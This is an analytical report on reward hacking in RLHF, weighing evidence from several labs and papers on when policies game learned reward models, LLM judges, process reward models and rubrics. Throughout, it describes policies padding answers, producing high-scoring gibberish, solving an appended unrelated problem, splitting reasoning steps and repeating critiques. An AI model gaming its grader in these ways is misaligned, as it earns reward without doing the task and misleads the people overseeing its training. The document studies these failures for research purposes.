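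## Whether the accounts hold across laboratories and model sizes

One team's stopping point is weak evidence about gaming, but the evidence would be stronger if several teams had cut their runs short for the same reason without learning it from one another.

### How independent the witnesses are

Karpathy and Schulman both worked at OpenAI, as did the researchers behind the most cited experiments, including Stiennon, Ouyang and Gao. Schulman co-wrote Gao's paper on overoptimization, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 lists both him and Karpathy as authors. Karpathy has not said where he saw the solutions ending in "dhdhdhdh". If he saw them at OpenAI, his only first-hand case and Schulman's experience come from one company, though they concern different graders.

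Lambert trained his models elsewhere, and the wordy PPO models he described were his own team's. His explanation of why quality rises and then falls comes from Schulman's talk and Gao's paper, so his account is independent evidence of the symptoms but not of their cause.

Some of the published checks have ties to the speakers too. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's summarization experiments with open models. Huang and Lambert both helped write TRL, a popular software library for this kind of training, which Lambert worked on at Hugging Face. The paper relies on a remark by Karpathy for one detail of OpenAI's newer reward models. Weixun Wang, another member of the team, co-wrote the OpenRLHF paper by Hu and colleagues, whose run went well. These ties matter less than the ones among the speakers, because both teams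 released their trained models for anyone to inspect.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates overoptimization with schematic curves based on Gao's paper, so it does not independently confirm that paper's results.

#### Who is free to speak

Schulman described gaming while at OpenAI but gave no step counts. Karpathy gave step counts once he was outside the large laboratories but did not tie them to a particular run. Lambert could be specific because his team released its models and code, but his account concerns a policy of only 13 billion parameters.

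Lambert also wrote in Interconnects that some prominent friends considered the open-source tools for large-scale RLHF "largely broken", and that these tools were out of touch with what industry used. His team's PPO recipe worked less well when they moved it from Llama 2 to other starting models. Some failures in public runs may therefore come from poor tools or an unlucky choice of model, and a large company might avoid these failures.

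Companies publish reports on their models but often leave out how they trained them. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, an account of how a team at Amazon trained an open model, complain that the details another team would need are the ones developers disclose least. Company reports also describe models good enough to release, so they probably make gaming sound less common than it is. Interviews probably make it sound more common than it is, because people tend to remember the runs that went wrong.

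### DeepSeek's 400 steps

The most direct support from another laboratory is a short appendix on reward hacking in an expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The report's subject, the reasoning model R1, has about 660 billion parameters.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, R1's predecessor, for 10,400 steps using only fixed rules, such as checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code. R1's final reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps and combined such rules with reward models for general requests. The team used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps. The researchers write that more steps with them "may lead to reward hacking".

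DeepSeek limited training with a learned reward to a few hundred steps in a model it released, for the reason Karpathy gives. It also kept neural reward models away from reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen policies game them in large training runs. Retraining the reward model could have helped, but the researchers considered it too resource-intensive and complicated. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, routinely retrained theirs.

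DeepSeek counts every weight update as a step. In R1's earlier reinforcement learning stage, the policy wrote 8,192 answers at a time, and the team split them into 16 batches of 512 and updated the weights once on each. Most of that stage's settings carried over to the final stage. If these did too, the final stage's 400 steps took only 25 rounds of sampling, which Hu and colleagues would count as 25 steps.

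#### What DeepSeek measured

DeepSeek took some care with the training data for its helpfulness reward model. It had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. It kept 66,000 pairs whose scores clearly differed, and made the preferred and rejected answers similar in length. The reward model had the same architecture as R1 plus a layer that output the score, so it was presumably about as large as the policy.

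The team still saw the policy exploit the learned reward. A chart in the appendix shows this reward rising during training while performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, falls.

That chart is weaker evidence of gaming than it first appears. The helpfulness reward model had learned only from questions that did not require reasoning, and it was not meant to measure competitive programming. A policy could lose programming skill while its everyday answers really became more helpful, as may have happened when OpenAI doubled the length of InstructGPT's run. Helpfulness ratings from people or a separate judge would distinguish this from gaming, but the appendix has none. The researchers' statement that they observed reward hacking is still credible first-hand testimony, and the chart shows that a longer run against this reward lowered competitive programming performance.

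### Length bias at MiniMax

MiniMax, another Chinese company, encountered the more common form of gaming, in which answers grow longer without getting better. For its reasoning model M1 (*MiniMax-M1*, 2025), the company used a generative reward model, a language model that compares an answer with a reference answer and returns −1, 0 or 1. The reward model favored longer answers even when a shorter one might have been better.

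The team tried to fix the grader before training the policy. They added adversarial examples and examples of varied length and quality to its training data, and changed its architecture. These measures frequently failed once reinforcement learning began, which suggests that the team saw the problem in more than one run. They then monitored the policy during training for answers that grew longer without solving more tasks, and recalibrated the grader whenever they found this. The report gives no step counts for these episodes.

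The bias toward longer answers also appears in other groups' data. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports that a reward model trained on Anthropic's public comparisons gave higher scores to longer answers when it scored 4,000 answers from a policy that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Singhal and colleagues had found length effects in three other datasets. Length bias has the broadest independent support of all the forms of gaming, because the groups used different comparisons and different graders.

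MiniMax did not compare runs with and without recalibration, but *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) contains a similar test. The reward came from a network that learned to tell the policy's text from human writing. The researchers trained two matched Qwen policies for 1,250 steps, one against a frozen copy of this network and the other against a copy they kept refitting.

| | Average length at the start, in tokens | Average length at the end, in tokens |
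|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward | 574 | 1,480 |
| Refitted reward | 553 | 648 |

Refitting almost stopped the growth in length, although the network could still use length as a clue. After more than 1,000 steps, the outputs of the policy with the refitted reward were still close to their original length. This is one pair of runs with an unusual kind of reward, so it does not show how long refitting would protect an ordinary reward model. It does support Schulman and MiniMax against Karpathy's claim in his video that a team repairing its grader can never win.

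#### Garbled text without gaming

MiniMax also saw text turn to nonsense for a reason unrelated to its reward model. The team was raising the limit on answer length in stages, from 40,000 tokens to 80,000, and late in each stage the ends of the answers became garbled. The team traced this to wrong answers, which grew longer much faster than right ones and reached the limit sooner. Penalties for the wrong answers piled up on the last part of the text and damaged the policy's ability to write it.

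MiniMax called its model's descent into incoherent text "pattern collapse", the term that Zheng and colleagues had used for a policy exploiting its reward model. Perplexity fell in Zheng's run as the policy settled into formulas, but rose in MiniMax's as the text became incoherent. A practitioner who remembers only that a long run ended in gibberish could have seen either failure. Karpathy's story about the mathematics solutions is less open to this confusion because the researchers saw the nonsense receive perfect scores.

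### Amazon's 29 iterations

Amazon's recipe starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. It has eight training stages, and reinforcement learning against a reward model comes last. Chang and colleagues say this order shortens the time a policy spends optimizing a reward it could game. They scored answers with an open 8-billion-parameter reward model, subtracted a penalty for excessive length, and released the policy from iteration 29.

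During this stage, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, rose from 83 to 89 percent on difficult prompts and from 39 to 53 percent on creative writing. Scores on mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks changed by no more than 1.3 points. A short run against a much smaller reward model therefore improved the answers, as judged by another model, without the loss of skill that DeepSeek reported.

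The researchers tried several sets of prompts. Training on an unfiltered set made the model worse at coding and instruction following. With prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning got worse. The researchers found that the reward model could not reliably judge complex instructions, so they used simpler conversational prompts. Their experience suggests that the safe length of a run depends on the prompts as well as the reward model.

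Every five steps, the team also measured the reward on Arena-Hard prompts, which were not in the training set. Because the team used the same reward model, this check could reveal a policy that did well only on its training prompts but not an error in the reward model itself. Amazon's account of the stage does not say that the team stopped at iteration 29 because it saw gaming.

Counted in answers, some of these runs are more alike than their step counts suggest:

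| Run | Steps against a learned reward | Answers sampled |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, OpenAI | 500 | 256,000 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 400 | Up to 204,800 |
| Chang and colleagues, Amazon | 29 | About 119,000 to 238,000 |
| Summarization, Huang and colleagues | About 1,950 | 1,000,000 |

Amazon's figure assumes the 4,096 to 8,192 answers per step that the team used in its general reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's is an upper limit, because some of the answers in those 400 steps were to reasoning problems scored by fixed rules. Still, three companies training general assistants seem to have stopped after a few hundred thousand answers or fewer. Anthropic's two preference models began to disagree at about 150,000, in the same range. The similarity could be coincidence, or the later teams could have copied the earlier ones, and the point where a team stopped training is not necessarily where gaming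 began.

### One recipe at three sizes

Production models differ from research models in much more than size, so isolating the effect of size requires keeping the rest of the recipe fixed. Huang and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of open models, repeating OpenAI's Reddit summarization experiment at about 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They ran each size with four random seeds, and every run used the same learning rate, a KL coefficient of 0.05 and a million sampled summaries in batches of 512.

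In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat those written by people nearly 80 percent of the time, and win rates generally rose with model size.

Two runs at the smallest model size failed. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had stayed below 20 with the same coefficient. The failed runs' summaries won less than 20 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5. The KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points from their reward, yet these policies still scored higher than the healthy runs on the penalized reward, which was the training objective.

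The failed policies wrote sentences without spaces. One summary began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia" and ended by asking for opinions and advice. Of the published cases in this report, this is the closest to the nonsense in Karpathy's examples. It came from an ordinary run with a KL penalty, whereas Zhang and colleagues had to search for their high-scoring gibberish and did so without a KL penalty.

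OpenAI's early reward models also overrated summaries that ended with a request for advice. Huang and colleagues trained different models on the same comparisons, and one of their failed policies made a similar request. The flaw seems to have come from the data, so another laboratory using those data could expect to see it too.

#### Policy or reward model

In these experiments, the policy and the reward model were always the same size, so the results do not show which of them mattered. The reward models offer a clue:

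| | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting human choices on validation data | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | About 40% | 73% | 77% |
| Overoptimized runs reported | 2 | None | None |

The smallest reward models agreed with GPT-3.5, which also judged the final summaries, less than half the time. A policy that scored well with such a reward model was therefore likely to score poorly with GPT-3.5. This suggests that the reward model was the weak part, which fits Gao's finding that a larger reward model delayed the decline in quality while a larger policy made little difference at the same KL divergence.

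Chance could also explain the pattern. If size had no effect and two of the 12 main runs failed, both would be among the four smallest about 9 percent of the time. The other runs at that size differed only in random seed and did not fail in this way.

A larger reward model does not always help. When Lambert's team tried one with 70 billion parameters, benchmark scores at the end of training did not improve. A better reward model might still have allowed a longer run without improving a short one.

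Policies with about 7 billion parameters can also game their reward models. Miao and colleagues used their outlier detector to stop runs early with a Llama 2 policy of that size. GPT-4 rated the resulting policies substantially better than those trained to the end against the same kind of reward model. It also rated them better than policies trained with a KL penalty, which the researchers think restricted learning too much. This is evidence against Gao's result that a penalty and early stopping have the same effect. But Miao and colleagues also used GPT-4 to label answers as gaming or not when they checked the detector, so an error shared by those labels and the final ratings would favor their method.

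#### How far the sizes reach

R1 is nearly 100 times as large as the biggest model that Huang and colleagues trained, and about 13 times as large as the biggest policy in Anthropic's experiments. Gao's largest reward model had 3 billion parameters. Within these ranges, larger reward models usually lasted longer before being gamed, but extending the trend to models with hundreds of billions of parameters would be a guess.

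DeepSeek's experience is a reason not to make that guess too optimistic. Its reward model had the same architecture as the policy, and the team still saw gaming. A weaker reward model might have failed sooner, but DeepSeek did not publish a comparison. A large policy may also find exploits that a small one would miss, and experiments on small policies would not reveal this.

### Runs that stayed healthy

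The OpenRLHF run by Hu and colleagues was short and showed no sign of collapse. To keep training stable, the team chose a learning rate of 0.0000005, a sixth of the rate Huang and colleagues used. They compared the policy with its starting point once, at the end. Its win rate was 63.5 percent, with a standard error of 3.8 points, so the improvement is probably real. Karpathy recommends slow, short runs, so this run's success does not conflict with his warning.

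The larger models in Huang's reproduction are a better counterexample. They trained for about 1,950 steps, with four weight updates on each batch, and the researchers reported no collapse. The best policies beat the supervised models even when the team compared summaries of similar length. OpenAI's original summarization policies lasted at least as long, and Zheng and colleagues kept a chat model stable for 10,000 steps. Summaries of about 50 tokens leave less room for padding than chat answers, which may partly explain why these results differ from the companies' shorter runs.

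Chang and colleagues "saw no serious hacking" in their instruction-following stage, where a language model graded answers against a checklist. They attribute this to the task, since following instructions was close to what the policy already did and left the grader little room for error. The policy's score also rose from 63.8 to 77.8 on IFBench, where a program checks whether answers obey constraints such as a required format. Because the language model did not grade this test, the gain suggests that the policy had not merely learned to exploit the grader.

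### How strong the support is for each part of the claim

There is strong evidence that policies game learned rewards. Teams at OpenAI, Fudan University and MiniMax saw this happen with different models and different comparison data, and Huang and colleagues released the policies that failed. The evidence is strongest for answers that grow too long. The evidence for outright nonsense that scores highly is thinner, consisting of Karpathy's and Lambert's recollections, the run-together sentences and a few similar cases.

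The evidence moderately supports the idea that trouble can begin within hundreds of steps. DeepSeek's decision to allow 400 steps is the closest match to Karpathy's account, and Anthropic's preference models also diverged within a few hundred steps, counted at InstructGPT's batch size. But neither company published human ratings showing quality falling at that point. Support for a general rule about step counts is weak, because DeepSeek's 400 steps may amount to 25 by another team's count, and several summarization policies improved over runs of nearly 2,000 steps or more.

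Learned reward models were not gamed in every run. At 1 billion parameters, Huang's recipe produced both healthy and ruined policies. Amazon's team saw no serious gaming in one stage and considered the risk real in another. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Amazon all took the precaution of starting with rewards that a program could check and adding preference-based rewards later. MiniMax then kept repairing its grader, while DeepSeek limited the number of steps.

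## Whether the accounts hold across tasks and kinds of grader

Most of the accounts are about chat and creative writing scored by a reward model, but Karpathy's limit of 10 or 20 steps is for mathematics graded by an LLM judge. Either the task or the grader could explain why his limit is so low.

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 change either the task or the kind of grader and keep the other fixed. They use process reward models, rubrics, and LLM judges with and without a reference, which is a correct answer to compare against. A process reward model judges each reasoning step separately. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. If the criteria weigh 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last gets 0.7.

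### Mathematics graded without the answer

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, give the most detailed account of gaming on mathematics. Like the judge in Karpathy's "dhdhdhdh" story, their graders saw only the problem and the solution. To make training data, an LLM checked each reasoning step of about 63,000 solutions 16 times, and the majority verdict became the label. The team fitted three graders of 14 billion parameters each:

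- An outcome model gives only a yes or no on the whole solution.
- A process reward model marks each reasoning step correct or incorrect, then gives a yes or no.
- A process reward model with rationales also explains each mark before giving it.

The team then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on 17,000 problems, with a reward of 1 for a final yes and 0 for a no. With either process reward model, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps. With the outcome model, training went smoothly until step 400 and then collapsed. Accuracy on test problems from MATH-500 and the AIME competition fell to near zero.

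The policy had learned to append a second problem that it could solve. One published example asks how many minutes a walk takes, and the correct answer is 204. The policy correctly worked out the walker's speed, 2.5 kilometers per hour, but gave that as its answer instead of the time. It then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, an unrelated exercise, and repeated it. The solution received full marks, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that the grader was judging the appended exercise.

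This exploit differs from both Karpathy's nonsense strings and the padded chat answers. The text contains no gibberish, but the grader did not check which problem the policy had solved.

A simple program stopped the gaming by giving zero reward unless the solution had exactly one section marked as the answer, exactly one boxed result and nothing after the answer. With that check, the policy trained with the grader with rationales averaged 47.4 percent on six benchmarks, against 43.9 percent for a policy rewarded for matching known answers. About a third of that lead comes from one extra AIME problem in each of two years, so it is safer to call the two policies about equal.

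These runs partly support Karpathy's rule for LLM judges. Two of the three graders failed within 100 steps, but the third lasted 400, and the format check made training stable. The comparison is even looser when measured in answers instead of steps. The team used a batch size of 256 with 16 answers per problem. If that means 256 problems, 100 steps used about 410,000 answers; if it means 256 answers, they used 25,600.

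#### Splitting and merging reasoning steps

Rahman and colleagues also tried to use the marks on individual reasoning steps in the reward. This led to two more exploits, and the format check did not stop either.

In one of the four reward formulas the team compared, the final verdict supplied 60 percent of the reward and the share of correct reasoning steps supplied 40 percent. The policy began to split simple operations into many small ones. A problem that took 19 reasoning steps at training step 80 took 39 at training step 270, with the same correct answer. Padding raises the reward because it dilutes mistakes. If two of ten reasoning steps are wrong, the share is 0.8, and adding ten trivially true steps raises it to 0.9 without fixing either mistake. This formula had the lowest accuracy of the four.

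Another version applied an update to a reasoning step only when the grader's mark for that step agreed with the solution's overall result. The number of reasoning steps again grew throughout training. The grader found few errors in very long solutions, so the filter removed almost nothing.

The opposite happened with a formula from earlier work that divides each reasoning step's mark by the number of steps. A correct step earns 0.1 in a ten-step solution but 1 in a one-step solution, so the policy put its whole solution into one step.

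| Exploit | Reward that encouraged it | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Appending a solved problem | Final verdict alone | One marked answer, one boxed result, nothing after the answer |
| Splitting reasoning steps | Share of correct reasoning steps | No remedy reported |
| Splitting reasoning steps | Updates filtered by the marks | "Step penalties", which the paper does not define |
| Merging reasoning steps | Marks divided by their number | "Step penalties", again undefined |

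#### Rewards without a separate grader

The team also tested a reward with no grader network. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the most common answer counted as correct. At first the policy improved about as fast as in the known-answer run, but training collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. A method from other researchers, which rewards a policy for being confident, failed at about the same point.

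Karpathy attributes gaming to the billions of parameters in an LLM judge, which leave countless weak spots. But a policy also gamed a majority vote, which has no parameters. On mathematics, a reward can fail simply because it doesn't depend on the correct answer.

### When the grader has a reference

A reference answer should make gaming harder, but it does not always prevent it. MiniMax's grader compared answers with a reference and still favored long ones. Another case comes from Alibaba's *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a reward model. The policy was therefore itself a grader, which read two responses, wrote critiques of them and chose the better one.

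Rewarding only the choice worked poorly because a model can guess the right one of two options. In the team's tests, 20 to 30 percent of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even from strong models. The team therefore also rewarded critiques that matched what human labelers had written about the same responses, as measured by an LLM.

Their first measure was recall, the share of the human's points that the policy also made. The policy learned to write far too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. Recall was a poor training target even though it had been accurate on ordinary critiques. In a trial on 49 hand-labeled examples, it was the most accurate measure the team tried, correct on 46 when the strongest LLM applied it.

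The team switched to F1, which penalizes irrelevant critiques because it also counts precision, the share of the policy's points that match the human's. But when the team extended training, the policy began repeating identical critiques late in the run. Its responses became very long, the reward for critiques rose implausibly, and its choices became less accurate.

Repeating a point could raise the policy's reward. If the human made two points and the policy makes one of them plus three irrelevant ones, precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. If the policy then repeats its good point three more times and the LLM counts each copy, precision rises to 4/7 and F1 to 0.53. The team gave the extra reward whenever F1 exceeded 0.5, so the copies would earn it. To prevent this, the team instructed the LLM to check for repeated arguments first.

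Wang and colleagues do not say at which step the repetition began. Their main runs lasted 1,200 steps, and preliminary runs of 150 steps improved steadily from about step 70, so "late" probably means after hundreds of steps, far more than Karpathy's 10 or 20.

They also trained a second network to predict the critique reward for examples without human critiques. Its accuracy declined as the policy changed when they froze it, but stayed high when they kept updating it. The decline directly measures the problem Schulman described, in which a reward model becomes less reliable on the answers the policy now writes.

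### Rubrics in medicine and science

The experiments with rubrics report training steps most clearly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions. They repeated each run, changing only the judge. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent of each.

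On HealthBench, a medical benchmark outside the training data, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the last checkpoint.

The team also counted how often the whole panel rejected criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. With the weaker judge, the share rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed below 30 percent and did not rise. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase under the weaker judge in medicine.

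This gaming was gradual, and nothing in these runs resembled the sudden discovery of a magic string. The grader's most common error was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. The number of errors grew during training, but the mix barely changed.

Even when the stronger judge was used in training, judges with the rubrics preferred the trained policy to its starting model, while judges without them preferred the starting model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, so a judge could apply them correctly and still encourage worse answers.

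Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained policies for 600 steps with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, about 20 times as expensive, scored the policy on benchmarks outside the training data. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 in medicine and step 200 in science.

| Policy size | Medicine: peak | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
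|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

The largest policy lost about a tenth of its peak score in medicine but a quarter in science. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini judges scientific criteria less accurately, which may explain the difference.

Yang and colleagues also removed a random 30 to 50 percent of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that no criterion earned a reward every time. This barely changed the peaks. In science, the largest policy still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the removal.

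The two teams' agreement on roughly 200 steps is weaker evidence because both worked mainly at Scale AI, shared an author and used the same cheap judge. The falls in score also appeared on benchmarks outside the training data, but on held-out questions from the training datasets, the panel's scores in Mahmoud's runs leveled off. Some of the loss may therefore come from the models specializing in the training questions.

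### Planting a flaw in the judge

Real judges have many flaws at once, which makes it hard to tell why gaming starts when it does. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one known flaw at a time. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with an LLM judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a particular format, blessing phrases or self-praise. They dated the start of hacking to the step where the bonus had raised the reward well above the judge's own score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

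Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight combinations of feature and task, and never began in the other two. The Tsinghua-led team suspects that in those two the policy hardly ever produced the feature by itself.

To explain the spread, the team examined the first 60 steps, before any hacking occurred. They calculated an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful than unsuccessful answers.

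| Task | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical questions | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | 1.02 | 68 |
| Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

Hacking started sooner when good answers already tended to have the feature that the reward model overrated. Rewarding good answers then makes the feature more common too, before the extra reward for the feature itself has much effect. This would help explain why length is such a common exploit, since longer answers are often better up to a point.

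Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly. The exception was a rigid format, which the policy produced only 66 percent of the time even when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features.

The researchers chose the size of the bonus, so the step numbers are weak evidence of when a real judge would fail. There were also only six runs. Deng and colleagues found that the start of hacking varied substantially between repeated coding runs, so the order of the three early cases may be due to chance.

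### One cause, different timetables

The evidence is uneven across tasks and graders:

| Task | Grader | Steps run | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Reward model | About 1,950 to 3,900 | Most policies improved; two small ones wrote run-together text |
| Chat | Reward model | About 80 to 10,000 | Length drifted within 200 steps; one team recorded a collapse, then fixed it |
| Creative writing | Reward model | 29 | Win rate rose from 39 to 53 percent |
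| Mathematics | LLM judge, no reference | Unknown | Karpathy's sudden perfect scores |
| Mathematics | Process reward model, no reference | 100 or more | Perfect reward by step 100, with accuracy near zero |
| Mathematics | The same, with a format check | At least 270 in one variant | Stable with the final verdict; split reasoning steps in other variants |
| Critiquing answers | LLM judge with human reference | 1,200 in the main runs | Repeated critiques late in extended runs |
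| Medicine and science | Rubric, weak judge | 450 to 600 | Quality on outside benchmarks peaked at 200 to 240 |
| Medicine | Rubric, strong judge | 450 or more | HealthBench score still rising at the end |

There is little evidence of gaming in creative writing, the subject of Karpathy's pelican example. Amazon's 29 iterations are too few to show a decline, and a language model judged the results. There is even less evidence on long agent tasks, since Schulman gave no step count for WebGPT and Lambert traced the TMax collapses to numerical problems.

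The accounts describe one phenomenon in the sense that training could produce every case by amplifying whatever the grader overrates. But the overrated answers have little in common. Some are nonsense, some correctly solve the wrong problem, and some are decent but meet half a criterion.

The step at which gaming begins seems to depend more on the grader than on the task. On the same mathematics problems, one kind of grader failed by step 100 and another at step 400. On the same medical questions, a weak judge led to a peak at step 200, and a strong one to no peak by the end of the run. When Yang and colleagues kept the judge and changed the subject from medicine to science, the peak moved by only about 40 steps. However, medicine and science both call for explanatory prose, so this result is weak evidence about a change from chat to mathematics.

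### Features that hasten or delay gaming

| Feature | Expected effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Error-prone judge | Earlier | Tested: two judges, same policy and rubrics |
| Overrated feature common in good answers | Earlier | Tested with planted flaws; six runs, a correlation |
| Exploit that is hard to write | Slower spread | One run |
| Format check | Later or never | Tested on mathematics; stopped one exploit of three |
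| Reference answer | Later | Mostly conjecture; cases point both ways |
| Free-form output | Earlier | Conjecture |
| Long answers | Earlier | Conjecture, with some indirect support |

A reference probably helps most when the correct answer is short. Checking that a boxed result equals 204 leaves little to interpret, but deciding whether a critique makes the same point as a human's requires judgment, which the policy at Alibaba exploited. Testing this would require training the same policy against the same LLM judge with and without the reference, which none of these experiments did.

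Format checks work because a program applies them, and persuasive wording doesn't change the program's result. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) extends the idea to rubrics, using fixed checks wherever a criterion allows them and showing the LLM judge only the material it needs for each remaining criterion. A judge that saw only the first boxed answer could not have credited the matrix exercise. But a check blocks only what its designer anticipated, and Rahman's check had no rule about the number of reasoning steps.

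Long answers give a policy more room to pad and a grader more to overlook. Rahman and colleagues' grader, for example, missed errors in very long solutions. The long runs on short summaries stayed healthy, which also suggests that answer length matters, but they differed from the chat runs in their data and graders as well as in answer length. In mathematics, a short final answer offers little protection by itself, because a grader without a reference has to read the whole solution to decide whether that answer is right.

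## Whether RLHF is "barely RL"

Karpathy used the short runs to argue more broadly that RLHF is a weak form of reinforcement learning compared with the kind behind AlphaGo. AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go.

In *RLHF is just barely RL*, Karpathy imagines training AlphaGo the way developers train chatbots. People compare pairs of Go positions and pick the one they prefer. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model can predict their choices, and the program learns to play moves that lead to positions the model scores highly. Karpathy thinks this would not have produced anything interesting. The real AlphaGo played against itself, and training made the moves that led to wins more probable.

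With the additions from his 2025 video, his argument goes like this:

1. The reward model predicts which answers people like. It does not measure whether an answer succeeds.
2. The reward model is a large neural network, so it gives some nonsense very high scores.
3. A team can correct the scores of the nonsense it finds, but other nonsense will remain.
4. A run must therefore end after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.
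5. Reinforcement learning with a true measure of success, as in Go, can go on for as long as someone pays for it.
6. RLHF is therefore a small fine-tune, and more computing power will not make it much better.

### What people like and what succeeds

The Go example is strongest where human judgment is wrong. AlphaGo's move 37 in its match against Lee was one that a human player would have chosen about once in 10,000 times. One commentator thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. Labelers comparing positions would probably have voted against it, and a reward model trained on their votes would have scored it low.

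The Go example applies less well to the writing tasks that developers use RLHF for. The rules of Go determine who won, whatever spectators thought of the position. With a joke, the reader's reaction is most of what the writer wants, so asking people which of two jokes is funnier comes close to measuring success. A summary falls in between, because a reader can like one that leaves out an important fact.

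Some gap remains even for jokes, because the labelers are not the people who use the chatbot. Lambert thinks even a nearly perfect reward model would at best be correlated with how well the chatbot does in use. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), which he co-wrote, suggests that this mismatch may exist because human preferences have no formal objective. In that case, a better reward model would narrow the gap but not close it. The paper also says that, judging by ChatGPT, the existing objective works well enough to deserve heavy investment.

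Published cases suggest that misleading preferences are a bigger problem than adversarial examples, although Karpathy calls the latter "much worse". Padded answers are much better documented than gibberish, and a reward model that reproduced labelers' preferences perfectly would still favor longer answers, because labelers do.

### Nonsense that scores highly

Karpathy is right that reward models overrate some nonsense. Zhang and colleagues found gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers on a leading reward model. Karpathy's explanation that the network has billions of parameters is less convincing, since larger reward models held up better than smaller ones in Gao's experiments.

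He asserts without proof that a patched reward model still has infinitely many such examples. Taken literally, this is false for any run that limits answer length, since the number of possible answers is then finite, though enormous. The bigger problem is that when a run fails depends on how often the policy writes an overrated answer, not on how many exist.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of containing nonsense that the reward model overrates. Over the 256,000 answers in InstructGPT's run, the chance of at least one such answer is about 23 percent. If repairs to the reward model cut the chance per answer to one in 100 million, the chance over the run falls to about 0.3 percent, and it would take about 69 million answers to reach 50 percent. In a real run, the rate would change as the policy changed, but the example shows how a reward model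 with countless flaws could still be safe for a long run.

Karpathy's claim that a long enough run will always find a flaw holds as long as each answer has a nonzero chance of exposing one. But the claim doesn't predict whether that will take 300 steps or 3 million. He conceded part of this to Patel, saying that repeated repairs would probably make adversarial examples harder to find.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats repeated repair as a game between two players. One player, the policy, searches for the answers where the reward model is most wrong, and the other retrains the reward model on all the human data collected so far. The goal is a reward model that holds up against the best policy anyone could train on it. By this standard, repair has worked once the worst remaining exploit does little harm, even if many small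 ones remain.

Nobody can calculate how wrong a reward model is, because that would require knowing people's true preferences for every answer. The team has to ask people instead, so each round takes time and money.

### Why the run has to be short

Runs need not all be short even if flaws always remain, because the policy also has to reach a flaw before the team's precautions stop it. In Zheng's stable chat run and OpenAI's summarization runs, the precautions worked for thousands of steps.

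Changes to the training algorithm may also delay the decline. A reward model's error does the most damage when it moves an answer to the wrong side of the average score for its prompt, because training then reinforces an answer it should discourage. If the average is 0.8, an error of 0.1 could do this to an answer that scores 0.85 but not to one that scores 1.6.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) introduces SignCert-PO, which weights answers by how reliable this comparison is. The researchers report that it prevented reward hacking and raised true quality further. If other laboratories replicate the result, teams could continue some of the runs they now cut short without changing the reward model.

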